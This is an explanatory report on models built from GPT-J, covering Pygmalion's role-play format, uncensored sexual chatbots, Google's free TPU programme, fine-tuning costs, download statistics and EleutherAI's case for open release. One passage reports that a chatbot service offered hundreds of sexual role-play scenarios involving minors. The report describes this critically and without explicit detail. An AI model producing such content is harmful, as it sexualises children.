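Pygmalion's prompts resemble a script. The first line gives the character's name and a few sentences of description, which PygmalionAI calls the persona. A marker separates this from the conversation so far, in which each message begins with the speaker's name. The prompt ends with the character's name and a colon, so the most probable continuation is that character's next line. Users can also put invented exchanges at the start of the conversation to show how the character talks.

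The card for Pygmalion's successor, in the copy published as Neko-Institute-of-Science's *pygmalion-7b*, has a worked example in the same format, with an intelligent assistant that complies with requests as the persona. After the assistant's greeting, the user asks what Zork is, and the reply describes it as a text game from the 1970s. The reply also states that the original Zork was written in the programming language MACRO-10, but its creators used one called MDL. The card warns that answers may often be wrong, and the developers intended the model only for fictional conversation.

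The card describes the conversation in the prompt as a "sliding window". When a chat exceeds the token limit, the oldest messages drop out while the persona stays at the top. The character therefore keeps its name and manner, but early events are lost unless the user adds them to the description.

### Sexual content and the move to LLaMA

Much of the demand for models like Pygmalion came from people who did not want a company restricting their chats. Character.AI, a website for talking with AI versions of real and fictional people, opened in September 2022 and soon restricted sexual conversations. For *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*, Weiss and Sternlicht (2024) interviewed the founder of a rival site, Chub AI, who said this policy prompted him to build it. They did not discuss Pygmalion, which appeared four months after Character.AI opened and offered the same kind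 of chat in a model people could run themselves. Pygmalion became well known for role-play, much of it sexual.

PygmalionAI warned on the model card that Pygmalion-6B was not suitable for minors and would produce X-rated text in some circumstances. Under known issues, the developers wrote that they had not tried the model enough to list any. They released it under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a licence from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Unlike GPT-J's licence, it prohibits certain uses, including exploiting or harming minors, but the developers had no practical way to see what people did with downloaded copies.

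Sexual material could have entered these models at several stages. The Pile already contained lewd text, and Lit-6B's developers added erotica. For Skein, KoboldAI repeated EleutherAI's advice to have a person check the output before release, but in a private chat the first person to see the output is the user it might harm. None of the model cards reports how often these models produce sexual text after an innocent prompt, or how they respond when a character is a child. The models' popularity is not evidence on either question, since some users chose them because they lacked restrictions.

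PygmalionAI soon replaced GPT-J with Meta's LLaMA. It made Pygmalion 7B by training LLaMA 7B on part of the dialogue collected for a later version of Pygmalion-6B. Since Meta's licence did not let the group redistribute LLaMA, it published only the bitwise XOR of the two models' weights. Anyone who already had LLaMA could apply XOR again to recover Pygmalion. Neko-Institute-of-Science also posted an already converted copy. Later in 2023, PygmalionAI moved on to Llama 2, whose licence permitted commercial use.

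Other developers of uncensored chatbots also turned to Meta's models. One told Weiss and Sternlicht that the jump from earlier open models to the first LLaMA "was huge", and the founders of eight services said they used or had used Meta's models. The founder of Chub AI, one of the eight, said its annualised revenue had reached more than $1 million. Weiss and Sternlicht found that it offered more than 500 text scenarios for sexual role-play involving minors, and that these were its most popular kind. They did not link any of the services to GPT-J.

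Experts disagreed about the consequences. Paul Bleakley, who studies online sexual abuse of minors, feared that such chatbots would make real abuse more likely by "lowering the bar of access". The psychiatrist Jacob Appel thought they might protect real children by giving some people an alternative, but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

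## How far the free computing reached: credits, costs and downloads

Every model made from GPT-J's weights benefited from the TPUs that Google lent to Wang. Most of the later developers needed nothing more from TRC. Databricks and Nomic fine-tuned their models on A100 GPUs, and PygmalionAI used A40s. But at least two groups borrowed TPUs from TRC for fine-tuning.

### Who borrowed from Google directly

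On the model card for Genji-JP, its Japanese version of GPT-J, the company NovelAI thanks TRC for the computing that made the project possible. The hobbyist team behind Lit-6B thanks TRC in much the same words on hakurei's card for that model.

Google lets anyone apply to TRC and requires participants to follow its AI principles and share their results. NovelAI and the Lit-6B team shared theirs by publishing the weights. Google also suggests a sentence of thanks but doesn't list it as a requirement, so TRC may have supported a model even if its model card doesn't include one.

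Whether TRC allows commercial use is less clear, because its FAQ doesn't mention it. Under Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, benefits "may not be used for commercial purposes". Those programmes give out credits, whereas TRC lends a quota of chips, so Google may treat them separately. People who only downloaded GPT-J had no agreement with TRC and had to follow the Apache 2.0 licence instead.

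Google's programme was also accessible to individual hobbyists. According to Ecosyste.ms, a fine-tuning guide was added to Wang's code repository on 12 July 2021, about five weeks after GPT-J was announced. *How to Fine-Tune GPT-J* (2021) starts by advising readers to apply to TRC, and says that with a free trial of Google Cloud as well, they should be able to "do everything here for free".

The slowest step in the guide is moving the weights. TRC grants TPUs only in particular regions, so the writer had to upload nearly 70 gigabytes from California to the Netherlands, which took about 12 hours. The user then changes the number of TPU cores in a settings file from 256 to 8 and starts the program. The writer's dataset had 1,147 passages. If each was 2,048 tokens long, one pass through them at the guide's speed of 5,000 tokens a second would take about eight minutes, less than the 10 to 15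 minutes the program needed to load the model.

It is hard to tell how many people followed this advice. KoboldAI trained Skein at 5,265 tokens a second, which suggests similar hardware but doesn't show who paid for it. ConvoGPT, the model PygmalionAI started from, appeared under the same account as Lit-6B, so its developers may well have had access to TRC. But the model card in hakurei's *convogpt-staging* is 82 bytes long and lists only a language, a tag and a licence.

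Adapted models often have short cards. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that an original model's card was on average roughly twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. Acknowledgements can easily be lost when models are adapted, so the two direct credits are a minimum.

### What adaptation cost compared with pretraining

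There are two ways to compare the later training runs with GPT-J's 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Where the developers reported the number of tokens, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens applies. Sigurd has the same number of parameters as GPT-J, so its share is just the ratio of the tokens:

300 million ÷ 402 billion ≈ 0.07%.

For Dolly and GPT4All-J, the hardware and the training time give an upper limit. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Databricks ran eight of them for 30 minutes:

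8 × 1,800 seconds × 312 trillion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or 0.03% of GPT-J's total. The true figure must be lower, since no training program keeps a GPU at its peak speed throughout. GPT-J's own pod averaged 40% of its peak.

| Training run | Reported size or time | Share of GPT-J's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Pygmalion-6B, last stage | 48.5 million tokens | 0.012% |
| Dolly, one epoch | 30 minutes on eight A100s | at most 0.03% |
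| Skein | about 265 million tokens | 0.07% |
| Sigurd | 300 million tokens | 0.07% |
| Dolly, ten epochs | about 5 hours on eight A100s (estimated) | at most 0.3% |
| GPT4All-J | 8 to 12 hours on eight A100s | at most 0.5% to 0.7% |

These shares cover only single training runs. Pygmalion's figure excludes whatever computing went into ConvoGPT. Nomic spent about $5,000 on GPU time for all its experiments, 25 times the $200 cost of the final run. If the other experiments used the same machines at the same price, the whole project could have taken up to 12% of GPT-J's computing. GPT-J's total also excludes Wang's trial runs.

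At the rate Nomic paid for GPUs, training GPT-J without free computing would have cost roughly $100,000. Nomic paid $200 for eight hours on eight GPUs, or a little over $3 per GPU-hour, and A100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 33,000 GPU-hours to perform the 1.5 × 10²² operations. If Nomic's run took 12 hours, as its model card lists, the rate was lower and the estimate falls to about $70,000. These are 2023 prices for rented GPUs, and Google may have charged paying customers a quite different amount for a TPU pod in 2021.

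Databricks could presumably have afforded that, but the hobbyists had fewer resources. In the discussion thread *Any plans for higher parameter models?*, a user asked Pygmalion's developer for a version with 13 billion parameters or more. The developer replied, "I don't have enough compute to fine-tune models that big", and asked for an introduction to anyone who did. A developer who couldn't fine-tune a model twice the size of GPT-J could hardly have trained GPT-J from scratch.

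### What the download counts measure

Hugging Face's list of models with GPT-J's architecture gives each model's monthly downloads and the number of users who have clicked "like". The list is undated, but its figures are probably from the middle or second half of 2024. It shows 1,390 likes for GPT-J, the same as on EleutherAI's page in July 2024, and 725 for Pygmalion-6B, the same as on PygmalionAI's page that September. By May 2025, GPT-J had about 1,490 likes.

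| Model | Monthly downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 390,000 | 1,390 |
| Janeway | 5,330 | 13 |
| Pygmalion-6B | 2,740 | 725 |
| Skein | 1,360 | 13 |
| Dolly v1, ten epochs | 119 | 310 |
| Genji-JP | 30 | 46 |

GPT-J had about 13 times as many downloads as the 29 other models on the list combined. Some of those 29 are not descendants of GPT-J. For example, three Slovak models use its design, but they have between 162 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which is too few for a simple fine-tune of the six-billion-parameter weights.

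Dolly had many more likes than Janeway but far fewer downloads. Likes accumulate from the day of release, so Dolly's mostly reflect the attention it got in 2023. Pygmalion's popularity had probably declined as well. A user in the thread about larger models congratulated its developer on 23,000 downloads, more than eight times the later monthly figure, though the user may have meant a longer period.

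A model's download count on Hugging Face does not show how many people used it. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small settings file. This includes HEAD requests, which programs use to get information about a file without fetching its contents. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the site does not remove repeat requests from the same user. An automated test that checks GPT-J's settings a hundred times a day can therefore add a hundred downloads.

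Old models seem to attract a lot of automated downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had access to Hugging Face's internal records and counted each user at most once a day for each model. Models from before 2023 still had a disproportionate number of downloads, which they attributed to outdated software that keeps loading the models without meaningful use. They cited vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests downloaded a small model from Meta.

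To estimate real use more closely, Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if it came within a year of the model's creation. That rule would remove all 390,000 of GPT-J's downloads from the 2024 list, along with those of Dolly and Pygmalion. It is probably too strict for GPT-J, since some people still choose old models. NVIDIA's documentation for a 2026 fine-tuning toolkit still includes GPT-J, but this shows only that the toolkit can load it.

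Download counts also exclude people who used a model through a hosted service. NovelAI ran Sigurd on rented servers, so its subscribers, more than 10,000 by CoreWeave's account, could write with it without downloading anything. Laufer and colleagues' family trees are also incomplete. They connect models through tags that name the parent model, so they can't include a model that its developer kept private or uploaded without the tag.

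In their trees, which include 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models, about 15% of the derived models had a different licence from their parent, and the changes were mostly from restrictive to permissive. GPT-J's licence was already so permissive that there was little to relax, and two of the best-known models built on it added restrictions. Databricks limited the first Dolly to research, and PygmalionAI added rules on acceptable use.

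### Clark's question about Google

In June 2021, Clark asked whether Google's official policy was that it wanted language models to proliferate on the open internet. He also wondered who at Google was supplying the computing and what they thought about it, and hoped they would write something. He was glad that EleutherAI, at least, had explained its arguments, though he might not agree with all of them.

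TRC's documents answer part of Clark's question. Google Research's *Introducing the TensorFlow Research Cloud* described the programme as a way to speed up open machine-learning research, and the conditions require participants to share what they produce. Open release was therefore a normal result of a TRC loan. The documents don't show whether anyone at Google considered the risks of releasing a large language model. Some of Google's engineers must have known about the project, because they gave Wang early access to new TPU machines, but that doesn't show they approved the release.

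EleutherAI explained why it planned to release an open model like GPT-3 in a post titled *Why Release a Large Language Model*. It argued that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's scale were not "world-endingly dangerous" because GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe. It said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

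EleutherAI also argued that secrecy would achieve little. In its view, more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release came when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple design worked with enough money. Several companies and institutes were already building similar models. If volunteers could build one in their spare time with donated computing, "just about anyone" could.

The donated computing is the weak point of this argument. A bill of $70,000 to $100,000 would not stop a government or a large company, but it would stop most individuals, and the release of GPT-J's weights removed that barrier for everyone. EleutherAI's answer was that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause more than 99% of the harm and that nobody could keep the technology from them, but it offered no data for either percentage. This answer is more convincing for state propaganda than for small-scale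 harms caused by many people, such as abusive sexual chatbots, where a free model that runs at home makes a bigger difference.

EleutherAI's last argument in the post was that restricting language models would not protect public debate, which already suffered from troll farms and recommendation algorithms. It compared the models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with. In a later statement to the US Senate, Biderman emphasized research more, saying that EleutherAI's founders believed OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back study of such models' abilities, limits and biases.

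### What developers could have used instead

Google's share of the credit or blame depends partly on what developers would have done without GPT-J. They had few alternatives in the summer of 2021. EleutherAI's earlier GPT-Neo was less than half the size, and when InfoQ covered GPT-J that July, GPT-NeoX had public code but no trained model to download. Without GPT-J, NovelAI might have had to rely on a smaller model until it released Euterpe in January 2022, in which case TRC's loan gave its subscribers a larger model about seven months sooner.

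GPT-NeoX-20B came out in February 2022 and would probably have existed without TRC, because EleutherAI had announced a partnership with CoreWeave at the start of 2021 and was planning to train on GPUs. Its engineers reused ideas from GPT-J, and without them the model might have been slower to train or taken longer to finish. It was also a poor substitute for GPT-J for people with limited hardware, because at two bytes per weight it takes up about 40 gigabytes, compared with GPT-J's 12.

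Hobbyists had a closer match to GPT-J from May 2022, when Meta released its OPT models, including one with 6.7 billion parameters. The licence ruled out commercial use, but that mattered little to a group like PygmalionAI. The user who asked for a larger Pygmalion thought the existing one did "way better somehow, even vs opt". That is only one person's impression, but it suggests that PygmalionAI had reasons to prefer GPT-J over a model of similar size.

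GPT-J was least necessary for the instruction-tuned models. When Dolly came out, Willison described GPT-J as "a much older model" than LLaMA, and Databricks cited the model's age to argue that little was needed to build an assistant. Databricks switched to Pythia less than three weeks later. Nomic needed a model with a permissive licence, but by April 2023 it could have chosen Pythia or GPT-NeoX-20B. Without GPT-J, both companies could probably have made a similar assistant at about the same time.

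### TRC in 2026

In August 2026, Google still offered researchers free TPU access on its TRC page, on the same condition that they share their results. The application form *Accelerate your research with the TPU Research Cloud* had stopped accepting responses by May, but Google still invites people to sign up in the programme's FAQ. EasyDeL, a software library for training models, has a guide for TRC users.

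lijiajie-git's *tpu-trc-quickstart*, a guide that its author last checked in June 2026, describes the current terms of a TPU loan. It says that grants usually last 30 days and include chips from the second generation up to v6e. GPT-J's training took about five weeks, so Wang would have needed an extension under these terms. Unlike the 2021 guide to GPT-J, this one is mainly a set of instructions for an AI coding agent, which claims and tests the TPUs for the user.

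The largest examples in the guide are groups of 64 chips. Google rates a v6e chip at 918 trillion operations a second, so 64 of them have about four times the peak speed of the pod that trained GPT-J. At 40% of that peak, they could repeat the training run in a little over a week. In practice it could take much longer, because Google can take back some of the free chips whenever it needs them. According to the guide, users keep those chips for only a few hours on average and have to save their progress often.
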